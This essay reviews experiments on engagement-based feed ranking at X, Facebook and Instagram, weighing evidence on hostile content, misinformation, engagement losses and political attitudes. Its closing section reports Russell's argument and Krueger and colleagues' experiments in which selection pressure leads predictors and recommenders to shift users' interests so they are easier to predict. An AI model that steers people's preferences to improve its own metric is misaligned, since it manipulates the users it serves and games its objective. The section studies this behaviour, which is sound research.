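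To test whether this matters, they built a simplified version of Twitter's 2023 ranker using 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled posts by the reliability of the linked websites, then compared how much exposure 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts would get under different scoring rules.

Changing the weights did little good. Of the 2,083 sets of weights tested, 74.3% shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. Ignoring likes and reposts achieved only 6.9% of the improvement that the paper's preferred rule did. Counting only quotes achieved 74.6% but would have produced a very different feed. The weights X published in 2026 had no statistically significant effect on the balance between the two groups and left the order of posts almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.995). Changing a weight can reverse the order of two carefully chosen posts and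 still barely affect a large collection. However, the simulated ranker predicted only replies, reposts, likes and quotes, so the test excluded the friend bonus and the penalties for mutes and reports.

Their preferred rule keeps the weights but multiplies the score by a "gate" that depends on predicted replies and quotes:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{slow}}-\theta)/s}}$$

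Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $s$ controls how gradual the change is. A post at the threshold keeps half its score, a post well above it keeps nearly all, and a post well below it loses most. The share of exposure going to low-credibility posts fell by 5.0% with a threshold of 1 and by 8.1% with a threshold of 2.

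The paper misleadingly describes this as narrowing a gap in exposure. In a check against posts' real view counts, low-credibility posts averaged only about a third as many views as high-credibility ones, and the simulation gave a similar ratio, so the gate widened the gap. The experiment shows that changing the scoring rule can reduce the exposure of unreliable sources, but not that these sources were getting more exposure than reliable ones to begin with.

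The gate also failed to pick out misleading claims. Among 400 posts whose claims were rated by a language model, the gate demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. Li and Gao then examined 851 posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would have demoted them less. One possible reason is that people reply to misleading posts to object to them, in which case replies would be a poor sign of quality.

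### What would settle what replies mean

The two studies lead to opposite advice about the attack in the opening example. If offensive posts provoke most replies, X should give replies less weight. If replies are mostly thoughtful, X should require them before it promotes a post widely. With a threshold of 0.2 and $s = 0.1$, which suit the example's small probabilities, the gate would give the attack a score of 0.394 and the photo a score of 0.037. The attack's score would rise from 2.5 times the photo's to more than ten times, because of a 3% chance that the viewer replies. The gate would make the feed worse if that reply is likely to be an insult.

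Neither study analyzed the content of the replies. Li and Gao support their interpretation by showing that posts with relatively many replies tend to be longer and to come from authors with more followers, while posts with relatively many reposts contain more capital letters and unreliable links. But these features of the posts don't show how much thought went into the replies. A long post by a famous senator can attract thousands of insults, and replying "liar" takes more effort than clicking "like" but not much more thought.

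Their simulation also couldn't have detected the feedback loop that Epstein and colleagues propose. Its ranker used data about the author, the post and the time of posting, but not the viewer, so it couldn't account for a particular Democrat's habit of replying to Republicans. Both interpretations could be right about different readers. Suppose that 1% of a senator's supporters reply to a post with questions and 4% of opponents reply with insults. If the audience is evenly split, 2.5% of viewers reply, and the post looks like a good source of discussion. A personalized ranking that rewards replies would place the post higher for opponents than for supporters.

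The most direct way to find out is to read the replies. About two-thirds of the posts in the election collection, roughly 27 million, are replies. Researchers could classify a sample of them as supportive, curious, critical or insulting, then compare the replies that reliable and unreliable sources receive, and those that civil and hostile posts receive. The answer may differ between communities, since Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked comments on controversial YouTube channels and found that almost none criticized the video.

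Researchers should also ask people who replied whether they were glad to have seen the post, because someone can write a careful objection and still wish they hadn't seen it. An experiment could then assign some users a lower reply weight, others the gate and others the usual ranking, and measure hostility, source credibility and stated preferences in all three groups. If the lower weight reduced both hostility and the reliability of the news people saw, X would face a trade-off that neither study could have revealed alone. X might be able to avoid it by predicting supportive and hostile replies separately and giving them different weights.

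The engagement explanation doesn't depend on all of this evidence. If replies have a weight of 5, a 3% chance of a reply adds 0.15 to a post's score, whether the reply would be an insult or a thoughtful answer. If hostile posts rank higher because they attract more of the heavily weighted actions, the objective explains their position even if nobody knows why people reply. People's reasons matter for judging whether the feed gives them something they value. Calling the objective "engagement" can't answer that question, whatever the weights are.

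## Whether showing less hostile content costs engagement

If hostile posts rank high because they attract engagement, moving them down should reduce engagement. The drop may be very small, though, because a small change to a ranking that maximizes engagement lowers engagement very little, if at all. So when Facebook gave angry reactions zero weight and users stayed as active as before, that didn't establish that hostile posts were unnecessary for maximizing engagement.

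### Small changes near a maximum

Suppose a feed shows 100 posts, 20 of them hostile. An ordinary post at the bottom of the feed brings in one unit of engagement, and many posts that weren't shown would bring in almost exactly as much. The weakest hostile post brings in 1.01 units, the next 1.02, and so on up to 1.20.

Replacing the weakest hostile post with an ordinary one lowers engagement by 0.01 units. Replacing the ten weakest lowers it by 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 0.10 = 0.55 units, and replacing all twenty lowers it by 2.10. The whole feed produces at least 100 units, so halving the number of hostile posts loses about half a percent of engagement, and removing them all loses about 2%. Doubling the change makes the loss almost four times as large because each replacement loses more engagement than the one before. Near a smooth maximum, the loss generally grows with the square of the change.

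In this example, the objective fully explains why the ten weakest hostile posts are in the feed, because the system sorts by score even when the differences are tiny. Yet removing those posts would barely reduce engagement. A small cut with no measurable loss is therefore poor evidence against the engagement explanation, which only large changes can test properly.

The effect is different when a ranking falls far short of maximum engagement. Suppose the system overestimates the engagement from every hostile post by 0.15 units, so that the weakest actually brings in 0.86 units and the strongest 1.05.

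| Hostile posts replaced | Change in engagement if predictions are accurate | Change if hostile posts are overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.15 | +0.60 |
| 10 | −0.55 | +0.95 |
| 20 | −2.10 | +0.90 |

Replacing the first few hostile posts brings the largest gains. If a modest cut in hostile posts clearly raised engagement, we could conclude that the ranking had not been maximizing engagement.

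### Six months with five other rankings

The largest test of this kind comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first 50 or so posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, replace or add to them. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers had randomly assigned 2,729 of them to the platforms' usual rankings and the rest to one of five alternatives:

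- **Uprank Bridging** favored posts and comments that classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit rated highly for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracted points for insults, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar qualities.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the posts with surprising ones, such as a Democrat taking a typically conservative position.
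- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable and engaging.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news organizations, matched to the participant's interests.

The first two changed the order drastically. Neither formula included predicted engagement, and both moved posts by an average of about 30% of the batch's length. A random shuffle would have moved them by about 33%. However, the platform had already picked every post in the batch, so even the lowest ones were probably fairly engaging. Someone who read the whole batch would have seen the same posts in a different order.

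The table shows each ranking's effect on affective polarization, minutes of use per day, and recorded actions (such as likes and shares) per day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Facebook minutes | X minutes | Reddit minutes | Combined minutes | Combined actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 | +0.19 |
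| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 | +0.64* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* | −0.55* |

The combined figures come from separate estimates and aren't exact sums. For comparison, participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit in their desktop browsers, and took about six recorded actions a day.

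Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 SD, a small but statistically significant effect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which would reverse about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. On its own, that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

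People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Yet Challenging Stereotypes increased the number of actions by about 11%, so a ranking designed to reduce polarization can also produce engagement that people don't value.

### How firm "no loss" is

Stray and colleagues report that the rankings reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. Total actions fell by 0.24 a day on Facebook, rose by 0.41 on X and hardly changed on Reddit. These figures are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they match the separate estimates for the two Jigsaw rankings almost exactly. The other three started about a month later, and the statistical model may have given them almost no weight. A simple average of the five rows in the table gives a gain on X of only 0.13 minutes a day.

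For the two Jigsaw rankings, combined time fell by about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.5% loss to a 0.2% gain. For the version that also demoted toxic posts, the estimated loss is 0.7%, with an interval from a 4% loss to a 2.6% gain. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of time. But in the invented example above, removing every hostile post caused a loss of only 2%, and this experiment could easily have failed to detect a loss of that size.

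The gain on X matters most for the engagement explanation, because a ranking that already maximizes engagement shouldn't gain any from a change. The researchers conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between what is good for society and for business. They may be right, but there are several reasons to doubt that this gain shows it.

The control group started with more time on X than the other participants (6.5 minutes a day against 5.6) and less on Facebook (10.4 against 11.4). These differences weren't significant, and the analysis compares changes in use, not levels. But suppose recorded use fell by 30% in every group over the six months. The control group's daily use would then have fallen by 0.27 minutes more than the others' on X and 0.30 minutes less on Facebook. The rankings would appear to increase use of X and reduce use of Facebook even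 if they had no effect.

The overall result also depends on a minority of participants who used X a lot. Among those who had used X for no more than five minutes a week beforehand, combined time fell significantly, by about twice as much as in the full sample. The loss on Facebook almost disappeared among people who hadn't used X at all during the baseline period, so some participants may have moved from Facebook to X.

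X's ranking maximizes a weighted score, not time spent or the number of actions. If a calmer feed led to fewer replies and more likes, the number of actions could rise while the score fell. The team could check this by applying X's published weights to each type of action among the 84 million it recorded.

### More or less hostility on X for ten days

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) targeted hostile political posts more directly. A language model checked political posts in participants' X feeds for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the feeds changed.

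An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in summer 2024. After three days without changes, a browser extension altered the treated groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%.

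Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each shift is about as large as the change in American attitudes over three years. In surveys shown in the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness, and the second group reported more, but these emotional effects had faded by the end of the study.

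In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant effect on visits, time, likes, reposts, replies or new posts, but the estimates were imprecise. Participants normally liked 4.7% of the posts they saw. Reducing hostility lowered this rate by an estimated 0.29 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a relative fall of about a fifth to a relative rise of about 8%. Average time was 42.2 minutes a day with the less hostile feed and 46.8 in its control group, a 10% difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

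Engagement fell, according to reports on the published version. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they saw fewer posts but engaged with those posts at slightly higher rates. A change can therefore increase engagement per post while reducing total engagement, which is the source of the company's advertising revenue.

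Participants also spent less time on X when the extension added hostile posts: 41.3 minutes a day, compared with 44.4 in the control group (p = 0.12). If the feed were already close to maximizing time spent, we would expect time to fall whether it showed more hostile posts or fewer. But neither drop was statistically significant, and the added posts came from other people's feeds, so they may have interested participants less.

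Before the feeds changed, participants liked 4.6% of the hostile posts they saw and 5.2% of other political posts, and reposted both at about the same rate. This seems to contradict the idea that hostility attracts engagement, but X also rewards replies. A post predicted to attract replies can enter the feed with fewer predicted likes, so weighting replies heavily could lower the like rate of the hostile posts that people see.

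### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a clearer drop in engagement. In a randomized experiment with 742 users, they used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The extension hid any post, comment or reply that a classifier predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed about 7% of everything displayed and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

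An index of engagement covering time, reactions, posts, advertisements and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The largest effects were on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes (9.2%) and saw 2.3 fewer advertisements (27%) a day. On Twitter, people saw 0.5 fewer advertisements (6%). At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, the loss on Facebook is about 1.5 cents per user per day, which would be a large sum across hundreds of millions of users.

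Hiding posts, unlike moving them, leaves people with less to read, especially in a comment thread, which doesn't refill the way a feed does. If every item took equally long to read, hiding 7% of them at random might cut reading time by up to 7%. The control group had nothing hidden, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of less toxicity from the effect of less content. Another group with the same number of harmless posts hidden would have solved this problem.

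Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that departing from an engagement-based ranking doesn't automatically lower engagement. They point out that time on Facebook hardly changed when Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer like-minded posts. But that experiment demoted posts without shortening the feed, so it doesn't rule out that hiding posts affects engagement.

A survey experiment with 4,120 people provides better support. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an 18% increase, although they earned nothing extra for doing so. People also seemed to want more money to read posts like a hateful one than posts like a similar neutral one, but profanity made no such difference. So toxicity can increase engagement without making the experience more valuable, though this may depend on the kind of toxicity.

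These results differ from the others mainly on Twitter, which changed its owner and its ranking between the experiments. On Facebook, time spent fell by about 9% in the hiding experiment and about 7% under the two Jigsaw rankings. Some members of the first team also helped run the second experiment, and both experiments measured time in similar ways.

### Short tests and long-run use

A company that loses a little engagement this month may still gain over a year if users are less likely to leave. Nieman Lab reports that, according to people who work at platforms, engagement sometimes drops when they test a well-intended change, then slowly recovers and ends up higher than before. But companies often cancel these tests before they can see the recovery.

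An example shows how a short test could mislead them. Suppose that a calmer ranking reduces each user's time by 3% but lowers the share of users who leave each month from 2% to 1.5%. After $n$ months, total time relative to the old ranking is

$$0.97 \times \left(\frac{0.985}{0.98}\right)^n$$

A two-week test of the calmer ranking would show a loss of almost 3% in engagement. The two rankings would be level after six months, and the calmer one would be 3% ahead after a year. A company that chose changes by their short-run engagement would reject a ranking that eventually produced more engagement.

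Experience inside the companies suggests that such gains are possible. After a workshop with platform staff, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that non-engagement signals, such as users' survey answers and measures of a post's quality, have much unrealized potential and can improve results for both platforms and society. If they are right, ranking by engagement alone does not fully serve the companies' own long-term goals, even if it maximizes clicks and replies today.

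Cunningham and colleagues also explain why companies haven't switched. Companies have far less data on these signals, the data varies in quality, and the trade-offs are complicated. A company might know that ranking by survey answers would keep more users, but be unable to predict those answers well enough to do it. This expert judgement is useful evidence about where the opportunities are, but it doesn't establish that reducing hostile content in particular would keep users from leaving.

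None of the experiments with extensions lasted long enough to settle that question. Ten days or six weeks may capture only users' initial reaction. Stray and colleagues think six months was enough for users to adjust, since earlier research suggests that this takes about three months. But deciding to leave a platform may take years and depend on what friends do. The similar login rates in the Bluesky study don't settle the question either, because participants had to log in.

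In all three extension experiments, participants kept their usual feeds on their phones, a limit that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team acknowledges in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. This could hide a loss of engagement if people who found the altered feed dull switched to their phones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues looked for such a shift on Twitter and found that people posted less from their phones, but they had no data on how much people read there.

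People in the hiding experiment shifted time to other websites, spending 1.8 more minutes a day (22% more) on sites the extension didn't change. A platform that cuts toxicity on its own may therefore lose users' time to its rivals, which gives even a company that wants a calmer feed a reason not to go first. It might lose less if its rivals made the same change.

A platform could test how close its ranking comes to maximizing engagement by randomly assigning users, on phones as well as computers, to penalties on hostile posts that range from barely noticeable to severe. If engagement stays almost level under the small penalties and falls faster and faster under the larger ones, the ranking is near the maximum, and the company could remove some of the hostility while losing very little engagement. If engagement rises as soon as the penalty begins, the system's predictions of how much people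 engage with hostile posts have been too high. Keeping the groups in place for a year or more would show whether the penalties reduce the number of people who leave the platform.

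## Whether ranking changes opinions, users and creators over time

Over a year, users who stay may change their minds or follow new accounts, and people who post may learn what gets attention. Any of these changes would alter what a feed shows, even if the company kept the same scoring rule.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiment on users' opinions took place around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The samples included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

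People spent about a fifth less time on the platforms without the ranking. The control group spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and the chronological group only 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). This is good evidence that the ranking did what its designers wanted.

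The table shows how the feeds differed. The chronological figures are calculated from the percentage changes that the center reports.

| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

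In the first two rows, the ranked feeds contained less politics and misinformation than the chronological ones. This doesn't fit the simple engagement story, in which ranking fills feeds with both because people react to them. However, the rankings also included terms for quality, which may have reduced the number of untrustworthy posts. Uncivil content on Facebook fits the story better, since it fell by 43% without the ranking. Facebook users with chronological feeds also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

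None of this measurably changed people's political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization. One possible reason is that the changes worked against each other. On Facebook, the chronological feed lowered the share of uncivil content by 1.4 percentage points but raised the share of untrustworthy content by 1.8 points, so the second change could have cancelled any calming effect of the first. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggest other reasons: three months may be too short, people had already used these platforms for years, and they also get information elsewhere.

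The same project tested removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but again left polarization unchanged. People also knew less about the news, because reshares include a lot of reliable news too.

### The emergency changes of 2020

Meta was changing the ranking while Guess and colleagues were studying it. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to reduce the spread of voter fraud claims after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. Their control group may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual.

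To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used Facebook's data on views of widely shared news links. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than usual. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

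The changes probably don't account for all of the difference between the feeds. Even if they caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout the experiment, the untrustworthy share of the ranked Facebook feed without them would have been 3.4% (2.6% divided by 0.76), still below the chronological feed's 4.4%. The experiment had already been running for almost six weeks by 3 November, so the true correction should be smaller, but a surge of false claims after the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

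*Science*, which published the experiment, ran an editorial alongside the criticism to warn readers about it. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said that no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing, and both Meta and the researchers said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the original paper conceded that a different ranking system might have given different results. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* still objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

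These answers deal more with openness and independence than with the size of the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups' feeds. The researchers could address the size by comparing those feeds before and after 3 November. If the gap was about as large in October, the emergency changes can't be its main cause.

The criticism also affects how to read the result on attitudes. If Facebook's normal ranking makes people more hostile to their opponents, an experiment that compared a chronological feed with a toned-down version of that ranking could easily have missed that effect.

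### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues could only test what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested the reverse. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Without needing X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 American users who completed the study, 1,206 (24%) had started with the chronological feed.

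Switching the ranking on for people who had started without it raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an index of views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on either. The table compares the groups at the end of the study. The first row is an average score from 0 to 100 for how closely people's policy priorities matched those of Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are percentages of each group.

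| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

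The first column stands out from the other three. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed looked much like people who had been using it all along, and those who gave it up hardly changed. We would expect this if ranking shifts people's views once and the shift lasts. But the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated than the rest, so the resemblance could be partly coincidental.

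Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect on political views, although the study had enough data to detect a full reversal of the effect of switching it on. A full reversal would have given an estimate of about −0.12 SD on the index of political views. The published estimate is 0.017 SD, slightly to the right, and its p-value of 0.453 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06.

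Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarization on X in ten days, but they targeted only hostile posts, while switching to a ranked feed changes many things at once. The shift in policy views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### What the ranked feed contained

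Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their ranked and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one, as we would expect from a system that ranks by engagement.

Posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, falling from 26.7% of posts to 11.3%. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and those from entertainment accounts 22% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common, compared with 3% for liberal posts. Huszár and colleagues had already found this conservative lean before Elon Musk bought the company.

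Conservative posts also made up more of the political content in Democrats' ranked feeds (9.3%) than in their chronological ones (5.4%). But with ranking, both sides saw an especially large increase in posts by activists who shared their politics. A Democrat's ranked feed could therefore be less one-sided overall and still contain more partisan campaigning from their own side.

### Why switching off might not undo the change

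Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to conservative activists, some users follow them, and the activists' posts then appear in a chronological feed too. Among participants who had started with the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account by the end.

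To see whether this mattered, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds these people would have had after the seven weeks. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of those who had used the ranking (an increase of 9.0 percentage points, confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). There was no such difference in feeds recorded before the experiment. This is direct evidence that ranking can alter the chronological baseline, as Lum and Lazovich's simulation suggested. However, only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end, and most of them had started with the ranked feed.

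A few follows can have a large effect because activists tend to post a lot. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day, then adds four activists who each post 20 times a day. The activists make up less than 4% of the accounts followed, but they supply 80 of the 280 daily posts, or 29%.

Self-selection is the main rival explanation. People who had turned off X's default ranking might differ from everyone else in ways that made them more responsive to its content. The researchers reweighted the sample so the two groups matched in age, education and other characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have chosen, and found that the predicted choice didn't affect how people responded. But they acknowledge that they couldn't measure traits such as a desire for control, which might make someone both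 choose a chronological feed and react differently to recommendations.

Newly followed accounts also can't easily explain the whole pattern. Only about 10% of the people who gave up the ranked feed followed an account that the researchers classified as conservative. Most of the others presumably saw less conservative content after the switch, but their views didn't move back. Perhaps opinions last because people remember persuasive posts, such as ones against aid to Ukraine, after they stop seeing them.

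An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give the ranked feed to new X users who have never chosen a feed setting, which would remove the self-selection. After a few months, they could switch everyone to a chronological feed and hide the newly followed accounts from a random half. If opinions moved back only in that half, the newly followed accounts would have been sustaining the change. If opinions didn't move back in either half, the change would be lasting without reinforcement from the feed.

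### One scoring rule, two histories

Both experiments, on Facebook and X, found that political views don't change much when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it. Ranking may still affect opinions, because almost everyone in the Facebook study had already been exposed to it, and removing a cause doesn't always reverse its effects. Gauthier and colleagues think this might also explain why people who stopped using Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment became less polarized, since leaving the platform removes the followed accounts along with the ranking.

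This means that to predict a person's feed, we would need to know their history as well as the objective. Imagine two people with the same tastes, one of whom followed four activists two years ago after seeing them in a ranked feed. X gathers many of its candidate posts from the accounts each person follows, and its predictions draw on what each has liked before. The scoring rule and its weights are identical for both, but only one feed is full of activists' posts.

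The history can also acquire a political lean by accident. If a news event makes conservative activists especially popular in the month someone joins, that person may follow several of them and still see their posts years later. An auditor who finds a conservative lean in the feed might then search the current weights for the cause and not find it.

### What people who post learn

Feedback can also change what people post, which affects everyone who reads them. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin, Doan and Crockett studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets. When users got more likes and reposts for expressing outrage, they became more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 participants in total supported the idea that people learn from this feedback. People also adopted the habits of others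 in their network, and where outrage was already common, they depended less on likes to decide whether to express it.

This study is about feedback from other users, which authors also receive on a chronological platform. Ranking affects that feedback because it affects how many people see a post. If a ranked feed shows an outraged post to three times as many people as a calm one, the outraged post may get three times as many likes even if each reader is equally likely to like either one. The author may then conclude that people prefer outrage.

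*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tests the effect of ranking more directly, in four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement increased the share of political posts that were moral, emotional and favorable to the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal it was to post such things, and this was linked to a stronger intention to post them. A ranking designed to bridge political divides reduced these posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were. However, participants only reported what they intended to post, and in the eight-week Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed had no detectable effect on what people posted.

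A platform's rewards shape what users learn to post. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) argues that users quickly discover that attention-grabbing posts get likes even when they are inaccurate. The paper proposes rewarding accuracy too, and reports that this can reduce misinformation without lowering engagement.

The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, and people learn from it what spreads, so what is available to read gradually changes. The supply could become more hostile even if no author learned anything or changed their style. This would happen if people who write hostile posts gained followers and kept posting, while people who write calm ones got no response and gave up.

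### Why experiments on readers miss this

A slow change in supply is hard to see in a short study. Suppose that 10% of posts are hostile, and that the number of hostile posts grows 2% faster each month than the number of other posts. After two months, 10.4% of posts will be hostile, which is too small a change for an experiment of that length to detect. After two years, 15% will be.

A longer experiment on individual readers would not solve the problem, because both groups read the same authors. Suppose engagement ranking has raised the hostile share of new posts from 10% to 15%, and the ranked feed shows hostile posts twice as often as a chronological one. The experiment would compare 30% with 15%, a difference of 15 percentage points. But readers would see only 10% if the platform had never ranked by engagement, so the full effect is 20 points. The chronological group is also a poor guide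 to how people would feel on a platform without ranking, because its readers see 50% more hostile posts than they would there.

Clementson argues that this explains how mixed results on persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the supply has become worse. The studies of learning suggest that it could, but hostile posts might also have become more common because politics became more bitter.

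A platform could test whether ranking encourages hostility by randomizing authors instead of readers. It would stop giving extra reach to hostile posts from a random group of authors, and record what they wrote over the following year. If their posts became less hostile than other authors' posts, ranking must have been encouraging their hostility.

### Does engagement ranking make users more predictable?

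The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system built to maximize clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. He thinks the system may push users towards extremes, because people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

A feed could get more engagement from a user whose clicks are easier to predict. In an invented example, Ana has a 50% chance of clicking on any post, whether it is about politics or sport. Ben has a 90% chance of clicking on a politics post and a 10% chance of clicking on a sport post. If the feed shows both topics equally often, each of them clicks half the time. Showing Ben only politics raises his rate to 90%, but no mix of the two topics raises Ana's above 50%. A system that could make Ana's tastes more like Ben's would therefore get many more clicks from her.

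But a user can be predictable and still nearly worthless to the platform. Cal, for example, has a 1% chance of clicking on anything, which makes his behavior even easier to predict than Ben's. Turning Ana into Cal would benefit a system rewarded for accurate predictions, but not one rewarded for engagement. Russell's argument therefore works best for changes that make people both more predictable and more likely to click.

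It also isn't obvious that a feed could learn to do this. A model like Twitter's heavy ranker learns to predict a user's reaction to one post. Its training doesn't reward it for showing something today that will make the user easier to please next month.

### How a short-sighted system could still change people

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that such an incentive can affect a short-sighted system through the process that selects it. In the paper's simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting zero for both is best in any single round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other becomes exactly zero in the next round and so is easy to predict.

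If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for one number adds 0.25 to its error but removes the other number's error, for a total of about 1.25. A program that adjusts its predictions to reduce the current round's error will never learn to do this, because it raises the error in the current round and lowers it only in later rounds. In the experiments, programs trained in this ordinary way passed the test by predicting zero.

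Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop. They trained several programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs that happened to make the numbers easier to predict did well, so the loop copied them, and many programs ended up doing this. The researchers also simulated a news feed, and they stress that they built it so that recommendations would change users' interests. Recommenders trained with an outer loop changed those interests earlier, faster and more than recommenders trained without one.

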